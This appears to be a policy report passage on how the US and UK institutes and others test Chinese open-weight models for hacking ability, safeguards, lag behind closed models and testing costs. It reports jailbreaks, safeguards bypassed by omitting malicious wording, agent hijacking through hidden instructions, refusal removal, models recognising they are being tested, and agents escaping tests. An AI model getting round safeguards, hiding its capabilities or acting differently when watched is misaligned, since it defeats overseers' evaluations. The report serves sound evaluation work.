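It then finds the model abilities and task difficulties that best fit all the results. On the published scale, a 400-point increase in ability multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model has an even chance at a task, a model 400 points stronger should succeed about ten times in eleven. The formula gives each model only one ability score per chart, so it cannot show that a model is good at one kind of hacking and poor at another.

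By this measure, GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model at its release. It was similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in overall ability and to Opus 4.6 in hacking ability. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* also found that it matched Opus 4.6 on 70 short hacking tasks, but only the older Opus 4.5 on longer simulated attacks. The two institutes mostly used different tasks, so their agreement on the shorter ones is decent evidence that the result doesn't depend on one set of questions. "How far open models trail closed ones, and what privileged testers see first" covers how many months of lag these matches imply.

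### What its safeguards stopped

CAISI gave GLM-5.2 30 plainly malicious requests for help with cyberattacks. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI added the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around refusals). It refused none of the ten ExploitBench tasks CAISI gave it next. The safeguards seem to respond more to malicious wording than to the task itself, so an attacker who leaves out the motive would get help.

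GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. The test measures how often a model answers and how much detail it gives, but not whether its answers are correct.

GLM-5.2 did best against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in something that an AI agent reads, such as an email. None of the 31 public attacks that CAISI tried succeeded. CAISI also has an automated system that keeps refining its attacks on a particular model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist this system for longer than other open-weight models did, but not for as long as the American closed models.

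The nonprofit SaferAI also tested GLM-5.2, and the model refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. This fits CAISI's ExploitBench result better than CAISI's result on openly malicious requests, perhaps because of how SaferAI worded its tasks. SaferAI could not finish the same hacking benchmark on Claude Opus 4.7 because that model refused so consistently. CAISI avoided this problem in its capability tests by using versions of the American models with system-level safeguards turned off, which an outsider cannot get without the developer's help.

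CAISI used GLM-5.2's weights mainly to run ordinary tests in private and under its own control. It left unused most of the deeper access described in "What a tester can learn from downloaded weights". It did not test a version of the model with its refusals removed, and it did not report training the model further to bring out hidden abilities. UK AISI made no special effort to draw out the models' best performance either, and says it probably underestimated open models slightly. Removing refusals might not raise GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score much, since the model never refused the ten tasks. Training it on examples of successful attacks might raise the score more, but neither institute's results can show by how much.

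### Kimi K3, before its weights were public

The next major assessment covered a model that nobody outside Moonshot could yet download. Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on its own apps and paid programming interface on 16 July 2026 and promised "Open Weights by July 27, 2026", according to SemiAnalysis. On 23 July, four days before that date, the British and American institutes published *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

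The joint assessment does not state how the institutes accessed Kimi K3, but they very probably used a hosted service, most likely Moonshot's own. UK AISI had written earlier in July that it would test Kimi K3 on the same basis as other open models once the weights were public, which suggests it did not have them. The assessment also attributes its selective set of tests to "the specifics of Kimi K3's hosting setup". Moonshot could still have made a private arrangement with the institutes.

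If they did use Moonshot's service, secrecy and limited capacity are both plausible reasons for running fewer tests. Moonshot would have seen the questions in any private test. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) reports that demand had overwhelmed Moonshot's computers and that the company stopped taking new subscriptions within days of the launch.

The institutes ran a large simulated attack called The Last Ones. The model starts with a foothold in a fictional company's network of about 20 machines and must complete 32 steps to finish the attack. UK AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. Each model gets up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

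| | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Leading US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached, out of 32 | 17 | 11 | 28.5 |
| ExploitBench score | 32% | 24% | 76% |
| Flaws on which the model could run any code it liked, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 on average |

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reproduces the institutes' charts and includes the ExploitBench scores for GLM-5.2 and the American models, as well as GLM-5.2's zero in the last row.

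Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts. Among the publicly released closed models that had done so before, the two strongest succeeded in six and seven attempts out of ten. The institutes conclude that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself, if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. Ten attempts are too few to show how often it would succeed, since one success is compatible with a true rate anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 45 per cent. The simulated network also has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and its designers built in a way to complete the attack.

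One full success may matter more to a defender than the average of 17 steps, because an attacker can easily try again and needs to succeed only once. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this.

Kimi K3's overall hacking score is less certain than those of the other models because the institutes had to estimate it from ExploitBench alone. As of late October 2026, three months after the weights came out, UK AISI's blog listed no follow-up test of the model. The security company Irregular reported in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to solve a challenge in one of the company's suites of simulated attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none, so Irregular ranked the two models in the same order as the governments had.

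Anzen Research audited Kimi K3 for signs of bad intent and published its logs and settings. It warns that some of its figures on refusals and knowledge reflect the hosting provider's filters as well as the model. The same problem may affect the joint assessment if the institutes used a hosted service. Anzen also found that the model almost always recognised that it was being tested, which makes its good behaviour in tests less reassuring.

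### Two scores for one model

CAISI's July assessment gives GLM-5.2 an ExploitBench score of 21.4 per cent, but the joint assessment two weeks later gives it 24.4 per cent. Neither document explains the difference.

Chance alone is unlikely to explain the three-point gap between the two scores. The first score has a standard error of 0.9 points. If the second was about as precise, chance would produce a gap at least that large roughly one time in fifty.

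The institutes may have counted flags differently. Lee and Brumley ran each task three times, and in their main results they counted a flag if the model captured it in any of the three runs. The test's public leaderboard averages the runs instead, according to Epoch AI. Counting a flag from any run never gives a lower score than averaging and usually gives a higher one. CAISI reports the percentage of available flags that the model captured, which could describe either method.

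Another possible explanation is coaching, an optional ExploitBench feature that reminds a model to submit its work or carry on when it stalls. CAISI turned this on for its GLM-5.2 assessment, but the joint assessment does not state whether it was on. In Lee and Brumley's experiments, GPT-5.5 reached the middle of the ladder on 22 flaws with coaching and 13 without, while Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro did so on 8 with coaching and 16 without. Coaching made no difference to the earlier GLM-5.1 at that level and slightly improved its results lower on the ladder.

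The model may also have run on different machines or in a different version. CAISI ran the 8-bit weights on its own servers in its first assessment. Different hosts of DeepSeek-V4-Flash got noticeably different results from the same weights, so such differences could plausibly account for three points.

CAISI also rewrote ExploitBench to run inside Inspect, which can itself change the scores. The blog post *ExploitBench* (2026) reports that Mythos Preview, with coaching, averaged 9.90 flags out of 16 on the public leaderboard in May, or about 62 per cent. CAISI, also with coaching, got 57.2 per cent. Since those results differ by almost five points, the three-point difference between GLM-5.2's scores in two set-ups is not surprising.

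If the model were closed, the discrepancy might have to go unexplained, but anyone with suitable hardware can investigate GLM-5.2. Lee and Brumley have published the code for ExploitBench and fixed the versions of all the software it depends on, so a copy built years from now should behave the same way. A university in Nairobi could download GLM-5.2, run the 41 tasks with and without coaching, count the flags both ways, and see which combination of coaching and counting method gives 21 and which gives 24.

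The same university could not check the American side of the comparison. As Shen (2026) points out in *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*, the institutes did not name the leading US models that averaged 76.2 per cent. That average is far above 57.2 per cent, the highest score in CAISI's assessment two weeks earlier, so the group probably includes newer models. Even with the names, an outsider would need the developers to switch off their system-level safeguards. A third party can therefore use the open weights to check how well the Chinese model performed, but not how far it trailed the American ones.

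### Whether to believe a rival's tests

CAISI published its first report on Chinese models, an evaluation of DeepSeek, in September 2025, and the way the US government presented it gave other countries reason to be wary. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous. President Trump's AI Action Plan directs CAISI to evaluate frontier models from China, and CAISI must also assess the state of international competition in AI. CAISI is therefore testing Chinese models as part of a government that wants American AI to win.

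CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. Under a common jailbreak, the most secure DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. Agents built on it were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow an attacker's hidden instructions. CAISI also counted how often the models repeated inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives. Measuring this is legitimate, but the choice of subject reflects American concerns, and another country's ministry might want an equivalent test of American models.

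CAISI's later reports credit Chinese models with some strengths, so they do not read like advertising for American companies. In 2025 CAISI found DeepSeek's models more expensive to use than a comparable American one. Its 2026 evaluation found that DeepSeek V4 Pro cost less for its performance on five of seven benchmarks, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. CAISI described Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking as only a modest improvement on an earlier DeepSeek model, but also as a sign of growing depth in China's AI industry. It also found that GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking better than its open-weight rivals.

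The British results lend support, though the United Kingdom is a close American ally and their AI institutes work together. Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026) argues that governing advanced AI depends on technically credible institutions, and that UK AISI is one. Its credibility may persuade other club members more than it persuades Beijing or a government outside any club.

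A low score deserves more suspicion than a high one, because a tester can get a low score without falsifying anything, just by not trying hard. If a model builds a working attack and an automatic grader confirms it, the tester's politics hardly matter. A claim that a Chinese model trails far behind American ones is therefore more convincing once someone with no stake in American success has tried and failed to get a better result. With open weights, an institute in Brazil or India can try, at least on the public tests. It can't rerun CAISI's private hijacking test, so it would have to build its own or take the result on trust.

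Outsiders can check developers' claims in the same way. In October 2026, Moonshot announced that it had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro (AsiaOne, *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model*, 2026). TechNode reported that the weights followed in early November, so a tester can run ExploitBench on both Kimi models to see whether the score has fallen. The tester can then train the newer model on hacking examples to see how easily the ability comes back. This second step is worth trying because UK AISI found, in its work on open-weight biological models, that removing dangerous material from the training data was effective but that the protection might not survive further training.

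## What testing costs and who can do it

An institute in Brazil or India that wanted to check CAISI's results would need computers large enough to hold the model, people able to run the tests, and somewhere safe to run them. Almost any government can afford to rent the computers for a few weeks, so in that respect it is nearly true that whoever can download a model can test it. Finding the people is much harder, because even large, rich governments are short of staff who can design a good test and interpret the result.

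### How much hardware a model needs

Large models run on accelerators, which are cards built to do huge numbers of multiplications at once. For a model to run at a useful speed, the cards' combined memory has to hold all its weights, and the memory this takes is

number of parameters × bytes per parameter.

The models in Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K2* (2025) collection have one trillion parameters, which take up 1,000 gigabytes at one byte each. Nvidia's H200 card has 141 gigabytes of memory, so a tester needs eight cards (1,000 ÷ 141 ≈ 7.1). Suppliers commonly sell and rent these cards in servers of eight. Such a server has 1,128 gigabytes in all, according to *GLM-5.2*, a user guide from vLLM, which makes free software for running models. That leaves 128 gigabytes for the intermediate results the model keeps for text it has already read. Longer texts and simultaneous tasks need more of this memory,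 so a trillion parameters at one byte each is near the limit for one H200 server.

The same sum for other models gives these minimums:

| Model | Parameters | Bytes per parameter | Memory for the weights | H200 cards to hold the weights | Eight-card servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen4-35B-A3B | 35 billion | 1 | 35 GB | 1 | Part of one |
| GLM-5.2, 8-bit | 744 billion | 1 | 744 GB | 6 | 1 |
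| Kimi K2 | 1 trillion | 1 | 1,000 GB | 8 | 1 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | About 0.5 | 1,400 GB | 10 | 2 |
| GLM-5.2, 16-bit | 744 billion | 2 | 1,488 GB | 11 | 2 |

Z.AI's page *GLM-5* gives the parameter count for GLM-5.2, and Moonshot's *Kimi K3* gives the one for Kimi K3. Kimi K3 has almost four times as many parameters as GLM-5.2 but needs less than twice the memory of the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2, because Moonshot trained it to work with weights of about four bits each. CAISI chose the 8-bit version of GLM-5.2; the 16-bit version would not have fitted on one H200 server.

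For each token, GLM-5.2 uses about 40 billion of its parameters and Kimi K3 about 104 billion, so Kimi K3 needs about 2.6 times as much arithmetic per token. Using only a fraction of the parameters reduces the arithmetic but not the memory needed, because the next token may use a different set.

For the 8-bit GLM-5.2, vLLM recommends one server with eight H200s and publishes the command that starts the model. A poorer institute could round the weights further, to four bits, and the model would then take up about 465 gigabytes and would fit on four H200s. But a low score might reflect the coarser rounding, so the tester would have to repeat CAISI's check against published scores.

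These figures cover only running the model. Training it further, which may be the best way to bring out hidden abilities, can take far more memory. A common rule of thumb for full training is 16 bytes per parameter, because the computer also has to store gradients and other running totals. For GLM-5.2 that is about 11,900 gigabytes, or 85 H200s. Testers can avoid most of this by freezing the original weights and training a small set of extra ones. This may be enough to remove refusals, but if it doesn't raise the model's hacking score, that result would be less conclusive than the same result after full training.

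### What a campaign costs

CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on a mixture of rented H200s and the newer B200s and B300s. In the last week of November 2026, a B200 cost about $9.52 an hour to rent and a B300 about $10.85, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). A B200 has more memory than an H200, so eight of them can certainly run the 8-bit GLM-5.2:

8 cards × $9.52 = $76.16 an hour.

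CAISI finished its assessment 22 days after Z.AI released the weights. One server running day and night for that long would cost

22 days × 24 hours × $76.16 ≈ $40,000.

CAISI probably used more than one server at a time, and five would have cost about $200,000. For Kimi K3, sixteen B200s would cost about $80,000 over the same 22 days. Fewer cards might be needed if each were a newer model with more memory.

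*Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026) gives a median rental price of $5.45 an hour for the newest generation of cards, though that group includes a cheaper gaming card. IntuitionLabs found that the largest cloud companies charged $6.88 to $14.24 an hour in September 2026. Renting one server for the 22 days would cost about $23,000 at the median price and about $60,000 at the highest. A national government could afford either amount, but some university departments would struggle to.

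The cost of an individual test is harder to calculate. In the simulated attack on a company network, UK AISI and CAISI gave Kimi K3 ten attempts of up to 100 million tokens each, so the test could use up to one billion tokens. The cost is

cards × hourly price × tokens ÷ (tokens per second × 3,600).

The speed depends on the hardware, the software and how many attempts run at once. The next table uses assumed speeds and B200 prices.

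| Assumed speed of the whole set-up | Time for one billion tokens | GLM-5.2 on 8 cards | Kimi K3 on 16 cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens a second | 116 days | $212,000 | $423,000 |
| 1,000 tokens a second | 12 days | $21,000 | $42,000 |
| 10,000 tokens a second | 28 hours | $2,100 | $4,200 |

Which row is realistic depends partly on what counts as a token. At each step of a long attack, the software typically sends the model a full record of the attack so far. A server can process this repeated text much faster than it can generate new text, so the faster rows are more plausible if the limit of 100 million tokens includes it. UK AISI and CAISI do not specify how they counted.

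Measuring a success rate more precisely costs more. Kimi K3's single success in ten attempts leaves its true success rate very uncertain. Ten successes in a hundred would narrow the range to roughly 5 to 18 per cent, but a hundred attempts could take ten billion tokens. At 1,000 tokens a second, running Kimi K3 for that long would take almost four months and cost $423,000. A tester could finish sooner by renting ten times as many cards for a tenth of the time, at about the same total cost.

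A campaign also contains more than one test. To test GLM-5.2, CAISI used 41 browser flaws, up to 285 hacking puzzles and 489 software faults, as well as the science and mathematics questions. Most of these tasks are far shorter than an attack on a whole network, but the tester may want to repeat each one several times. A score means little without other models' scores to compare it with, so the tester must also run those models or trust someone else's results.

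A government that tests often could buy the hardware. IntuitionLabs cites an estimate of $400,000 to $500,000 for a server with eight B200s. Renting one at $76.16 an hour costs as much after seven to nine months of continuous use, not counting the owner's bills for electricity, cooling and repairs. An institute that tests a few models a year would therefore save money by renting. It might still buy a server to keep its test questions off a cloud company's machines, especially if the company is foreign.

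Governments also cannot assume that the hardware will soon cost less. Sarı's median price for the newest cards rose from $2.12 an hour in October 2024 to $5.45 in November 2026, although some of that increase may reflect the addition of more expensive cards to the group. Older cards have stayed much cheaper, but each has less memory, and the largest open models have grown.

### What money buys less easily

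Renting one server costs about $55,000 a month. If a specialist costs a government $150,000 a year, five specialists cost $62,500 a month, and the government first has to find them. AI companies want the same people and can usually pay them better.

The EU's AI Office, an example of a large regulator, has more than 140 staff, including over 40 in its AI safety unit, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*. Most of the unit's staff have technical backgrounds, particularly in cybersecurity. The Commission gave these figures after a member of the European Parliament asked whether the EU had the technical capacity to enforce its rules on advanced models.

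Even so, the EU issued a €9 million tender in July 2025 for outside technical help with evaluating models, according to Pulse-Z's *The benchmark game*. That sum would rent an eight-card server for more than a decade at current prices, so most of the money is presumably for expertise. The European Commission (2026) has also announced a call to set up an EU evaluation capacity, which it expects to have in 2027. If the EU needs contractors and several years, a country with a dozen civil servants working on all of its digital policy can't expect to build the same capacity alone.

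An inexperienced team can also do harm by underestimating what a model can do. The model will get a low score if it runs out of time, receives badly formatted instructions or loses its connection to the tools, and the ministry may then conclude that it is harmless. A team can guard against this by reproducing the developer's published results, but Z.AI had published none for hacking.

**Software** is the easiest part to share. UK AISI's free framework, Inspect, comes with ready-made versions of some tests, and CAISI took its science olympiad questions from that collection. Other public tests include ExploitBench and CTF-Archive, a set of hacking puzzles that CAISI built from a teaching platform at Arizona State University. An institute with two good engineers could therefore start with many of the tests the American government uses.

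**Private test questions** are harder to share because they lose their value once developers can train on them. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI notes that evaluators increasingly keep their questions private for this reason. It adds that models now score almost perfectly on many older tests, and that realistic tests, in which a model carries out a task, cost more to build than a quiz. Few organisations have invested enough to build them. CAISI could lend its private hijacking test to one trusted partner, but if it gave the test to a hundred governments, somebody would probably leak it. Each government could write its own questions, but this requires the same scarce specialists.

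**Cyber expertise** is easier to share once experts have built a test. Experts had to build the simulated company network that Kimi K3 attacked, but a program can check whether the model has reached each step, so running the test takes less skill than building it. ExploitBench works the same way. A small institute could borrow such a test from a larger one and still get a defensible result.

**Biological expertise** is much harder to share. No program can reliably check whether a model's advice on growing a virus would work, so someone who knows the answer has to judge it. For the most dangerous questions, few people know the answer, and governments have good reasons not to let them write it down for wide circulation. CAISI's biology test of GLM-5.2 did not check whether the answers were correct, so it is useful evidence about the model's refusals but weak evidence about how much the model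 would help an attacker. A government without its own biodefence scientists could probably repeat a test like this, but not the more important test of how much a model would help an attacker.

**Secure facilities** fall in between. Testers need machines that are cut off from the internet or tightly controlled, and staff to monitor them, because AI agents have already escaped from tests. Several countries could share one facility. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, and the Commission's science service, the Joint Research Centre (JRC), are building a common platform due by the end of 2026. It will let organisations in sectors such as energy, finance and health try out AI tools on mock networks.

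### Who tests Chinese models in practice

Three EU officials confirmed to Politico in October 2026 that ENISA and the JRC are also testing Chinese open-weight models. The JRC includes them in a wider study of the capabilities, limitations and risks of American, European and Chinese systems. *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the JRC tests the models on its own secure machines and did not seek special permission from their developers.

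This is good evidence for the premise, because a public body outside the United States and the United Kingdom has done such testing. But a second Commission official told Politico that safety and security are not the main focus of the JRC's tests. ENISA's tests of "a couple" of Chinese models are closer in subject to a dangerous-capability evaluation, though its director gave no details.

By October, ENISA had access to advanced closed models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* reports that access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 came only after months of negotiation. OpenAI gave ENISA access to GPT-6 Astra soon after its release. The EU also has the AI Act, which lets regulators examine the riskiest general-purpose models. A small country with no such law and a small market would have far less to bargain with, so avoiding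 negotiation by using open weights would help it more than it would help the EU.

Some small countries already run narrower tests. Estonia's Foreign Intelligence Service tested DeepSeek for biased or incomplete answers and published the result in its 2026 security report. The service found that the model concealed key information about Estonia's security and inserted Chinese propaganda, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. CEPA describes two other European studies of Chinese models, one by the non-profit Policy Genome and one with funding from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency.

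A test like Estonia's needs people who know Estonian security well enough to notice what an answer leaves out, and Estonia has more of them than CAISI does. The test doesn't need a simulated network or a team of engineers. Because it tests political content, it cannot show whether DeepSeek's models would help someone attack the Estonian power grid.

Local knowledge may matter for dangerous capabilities too. The UN Panel reports that models produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little machine-readable text than in English. Its example is an AI-assisted scam in East Africa, which might use mobile payment services and local languages that an American or British tester would not think of. An institute in Nairobi could take a public set of harmful requests, translate it into Swahili and Kikuyu, add requests based on frauds that Kenyan police have seen, and compare the refusal rates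 with those in English. The institute would need one server and some capable linguists, and it could find something CAISI had missed.

Kenya, Singapore, Japan and South Korea belong to the International Network. Membership lets them learn from colleagues, but does not by itself show that they can carry out a full evaluation of a frontier model. According to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025), three members, including the EU's AI Office, ran the tests of AI agents in the cybersecurity part of the Network's third joint exercise. Other members may have contributed in other ways, but these three did the most demanding work.

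Whether a state can test these models therefore depends on the test. Almost any state can check how a model answers questions about its own country or in its own languages. A state with a few good engineers can run public tests of a model's hacking ability and confirm or dispute a published score. Most governments still can't build new private tests or find out whether a model gives real help with a biological weapon, even with the weights.

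### What the UN Panel found, and what it may do

The UN Panel's *Preliminary Report* finds that most countries, including many advanced economies, cannot assess the most capable models or take a meaningful part in governing them. Computing power, evaluation skills and data are concentrated where companies build AI. As a result, most UN member states depend on systems they cannot build, inspect, audit or fully adapt to local conditions.

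Open weights change part of this finding. The Panel accepts that they let a country keep sensitive data at home and use a model that the developer cannot withdraw. But the country still needs people who know what to look for, and the Panel reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Its source is a 2024 article, and some governments have hired since then, but the EU's tender and its plans for 2027 suggest that the shortage continues.

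According to the Panel, the United States had 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters in 2025, China had 15 per cent and all other countries had 10 per cent. This concentration matters a great deal to a country that wants to train a frontier model, but less to one that only wants to test a model, which takes perhaps eight or sixteen cards for a few weeks. It matters for testing mainly because the country may have to rent the cards from a foreign company, which could refuse or come under pressure from its own government.

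The Panel suggests that countries could spread the expertise by setting up national or regional AI safety institutes and sending specialists to work in one another's regulators. It says the Global Fund on AI that the UN Secretary-General has proposed could pay for some of this. A regional institute seems the most promising option for testing, because ten countries could share one team and one secure facility instead of each having to find its own specialists. But the institute would have to decide which member's concerns to test first.

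A UN body could afford the hardware as easily as a ministry could. The JRC's study shows that an organisation serving many states can test open models on its own machines, though the JRC is an established science service with its own laboratories and staff. The UN Panel, by contrast, describes itself as the only standing UN mechanism with a mandate for regular scientific assessment of AI, by which it means weighing evidence that others have produced. Its chart of progress on AI benchmarks, for example, uses data from the research group Epoch AI. Its 40 experts could compare CAISI's results on GLM-5.2 with UK AISI's and judge which were more reliable without running the model.

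General Assembly resolution 79/325 also limits the activities of the Panel and the Dialogue to "the non-military domain". The *Preliminary Report* therefore leaves out military uses of AI and autonomous weapons. The Panel treats the malicious use of chemical and biological technologies as outside its mandate to the extent that it concerns the military domain.

This line is hard to draw for a test of dangerous capabilities. The same report lists chemical and biological attacks by non-state actors among the subjects that still have too little evidence for confident conclusions, so the Panel evidently considers those attacks within its remit. But a model that can explain how to make a pathogen more infectious can explain it to a terrorist or to an army's weapons laboratory, and a test of that ability gives the same score for both. The Panel could presumably report the score as evidence about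 terrorism, but it could not discuss what the score means for state weapons programmes. Cyberattacks raise the same problem, because the attackers best able to use a capable model may well be military units.

The Panel plans short thematic briefs between its annual reports, and one could cover tests of open-weight models. The subjects it has named so far include child safety, the environment and how well governance instruments work, but the list is open. Member states could also give the Panel new tasks, which it has said it is ready to take on. If they wanted it to run tests as well as read test results, they would have to provide engineers, computers and a secure place to work, and the General Assembly's ban on military subjects would still apply.

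## How far open models trail closed ones, and what privileged testers see first

A government with engineers and a rented server can still test only the models it can download, and those trail the best closed models. Most estimates from 2026 put the capability lag at three to nine months. During that time, institutes to which developers give early access can learn things about the strongest models that outsiders cannot check. This advantage lasts longer if the institutes got access well before release, and it may never end for a model the developer doesn't release.

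### Turning scores into months

An open model's lag on a given set of tests is the time from the date a closed model first scored as well to the open model's release date.

With CAISI's examination method, described in "How a government tests a downloaded model", the difference between two models' scores converts into odds:

odds ratio = 10^(gap ÷ 400).

Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so an even chance means odds of 1 and a 90 per cent chance means odds of 9.

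CAISI (2026) applied this method to DeepSeek V4 Pro in an evaluation published on 1 May 2026. The model got 800 points. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came out the day before DeepSeek previewed V4, got 1,260. The gap is 460 points, and

10^(460 ÷ 400) = 10^1.15 ≈ 14.

GPT-5.5 therefore had about 14 times DeepSeek's odds of solving any given task. It should solve about 93 per cent of the tasks that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, and about 61 per cent of those that DeepSeek has a one-in-ten chance of solving. Anthropic's Opus 4.6, released eleven weeks before DeepSeek V4, scored 199 points higher than V4, which gives it about three times V4's odds.

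The American model that performed most like V4 Pro was GPT-5. OpenAI released it on 7 August 2025, eight and a half months before DeepSeek's preview on 24 April 2026. CAISI puts the lag at about eight months.

If GPT-5's score was about 800 points, these figures imply that American models gained about 460 points in eight and a half months, or roughly 54 a month. CAISI's margin of error on V4 Pro's score is 28 points either way, or about half a month of progress at that rate. The choice of tests affects the estimated gap far more. On the tests that DeepSeek itself reported, V4 looked about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old.

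### Why the estimates differ

In July, CAISI rated GLM-5.2 level with GPT-5.2, released in December, on overall capability and with Opus 4.6, released in February, on hacking. That puts GLM-5.2 about six months behind overall and a little over four months behind in hacking.

Open models appeared to gain two months on the frontier between May and July, but CAISI changed its tests in between, and part of the gain may come from leaving out a test on which a Chinese model had done badly. In May, CAISI gave abstract reasoning a fifth of the weight. The only such test it ran on V4 Pro was ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro scored 46 per cent and GPT-5.5 scored 79. The list of tests behind the July figure does not include ARC-AGI-2.

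CAISI also compares Chinese models with American ones, rather than open models with closed ones. This has made little difference while the best Chinese models have been open. If a closed model such as Alibaba's Qwen4-Max became the best Chinese model, the lag CAISI measures could shrink even if the models an outside government can download had not improved.

UK AISI compares open with closed models directly, but only on hacking. It found GLM-5.2 four months behind on short tasks and just under seven months behind on longer simulated attacks. DeepSeek V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. It did worse in the attack on a simulated company network than Anthropic's Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not itself been at the frontier of hacking ability. UK AISI puts less weight on the simulated attacks because it has fewer of them. It also can't tell whether a model stalls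 because it lacks a hacking skill or because it can't keep a long plan going.

The research group Epoch AI found that open models trailed closed ones by an average of only four months from January to May 2026. It combines many tests into an index. For each day in the period, it takes the best open model available and finds the last date on which no closed model was significantly better, and the lag is the time since that date.

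"Significantly better" is a demanding standard. Epoch AI repeatedly draws random samples from its test results and recalculates the index for each one. If the open model scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples, Epoch AI treats it as having plausibly caught up. When Epoch AI instead required the open model to have the higher score outright, the average lag rose to six months.

Daily averaging, by contrast, raises the measured lag. An open model that is four months behind on its release day will be five months behind a month later if no better open model has replaced it. CAISI and UK AISI measure the lag only on release day.

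The blogger yaroslavvb (2026) got one of the shortest estimates of the lag in *How far behind is open-source AI?* by applying D − T to a public index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. GLM-5.2 scored 51, a level GPT-5.4 had reached 3.4 months earlier. The best closed model, Claude Fable 5, was already at 60.

Two autumn estimates of the lag are longer. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a list of the group's findings, open models trailed by about seven months in September on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. In October, Barry reported in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model on Epoch AI's hacking index, matched the level closed models had reached six to seven months earlier.

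| Published | Source | Open model | Subject | Lag in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | Best available, averaged since 2023 | General | 3 |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General | About 8 |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | Best available, averaged from January to May | General | 4, or 6 under the stricter rule |
| June 2026 | yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General | 3.4 |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General | About 6 |
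| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | About 4 |
| July 2026 | UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Hacking | 4 to 7 |
| September 2026 | Epoch AI | Open models generally | Furniture assembly | About 7 |
| October 2026 | Barry | GLM-5.3 | Hacking | 6 to 7 |

Even for one model, GLM-5.2, the lag ranges from 3.4 months to almost seven across four of these rows. A single lag figure is therefore not very informative without the subject and the tests.

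The trend is also unclear. UK AISI had measured a lag of six to ten months in hacking for open models released between January and September 2025, so four to seven months was a narrower gap. But Epoch AI's estimate of the general lag rose from three months to four, and its hacking figure for October is near the top of UK AISI's summer range. The groups use different tests, so the safest conclusion is that open models have stayed well under a year behind closed ones and have not steadily caught up.

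Some observers expect the lag to grow. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that it could reach nine months as American export controls limit China's supply of chips. The article also cites a crackdown on distillation, which is training a model on a stronger model's answers. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with a second committee, claims that much of the apparent progress of Chinese models comes from capabilities extracted from American ones. If that is right, American companies could lengthen the lag by making their models harder to copy.

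### Public and private tests

Open models trail closed ones by less on tests that their developers can see. *How far behind are open models* compares results on 17 tests, nine public and eight private. It estimates that open models were roughly four to six months behind on the public tests and eight to ten months behind on the private ones.

A developer can, without cheating, train a model on problems similar to those in a well-known test, or choose between versions by their scores on it. The model will then improve more on that test than on real work. Every developer has reason to do this, but Epoch AI thinks developers of open models probably do it more aggressively, and gives this as one reason its four-month figure may be too low.

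The DeepSeek evaluation shows the same pattern. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests, so on mathematics alone it would not trail that model. But it scored 44 per cent against 60 for Opus 4.6 on the private PortBench, and 46 against 63 on ARC-AGI-2, for which CAISI used questions that only a few outsiders may have seen.

Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, though, because V4 Pro also trailed Opus 4.6 by an estimated 14 points on the public hacking puzzles in CTF-Archive. The mathematics tests may be too easy to separate the models, since all four models CAISI compared scored at least 90 per cent on each of them. PortBench and the hacking puzzles take many steps, which gives a weaker model more chances to go wrong. CAISI settled on its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst, though it still decided which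 tests to include.

A ministry outside the clubs mostly has to use public tests. If it relies on them to judge the model on its server, it will probably underestimate how far that model trails the frontier.

### What admitted testers get

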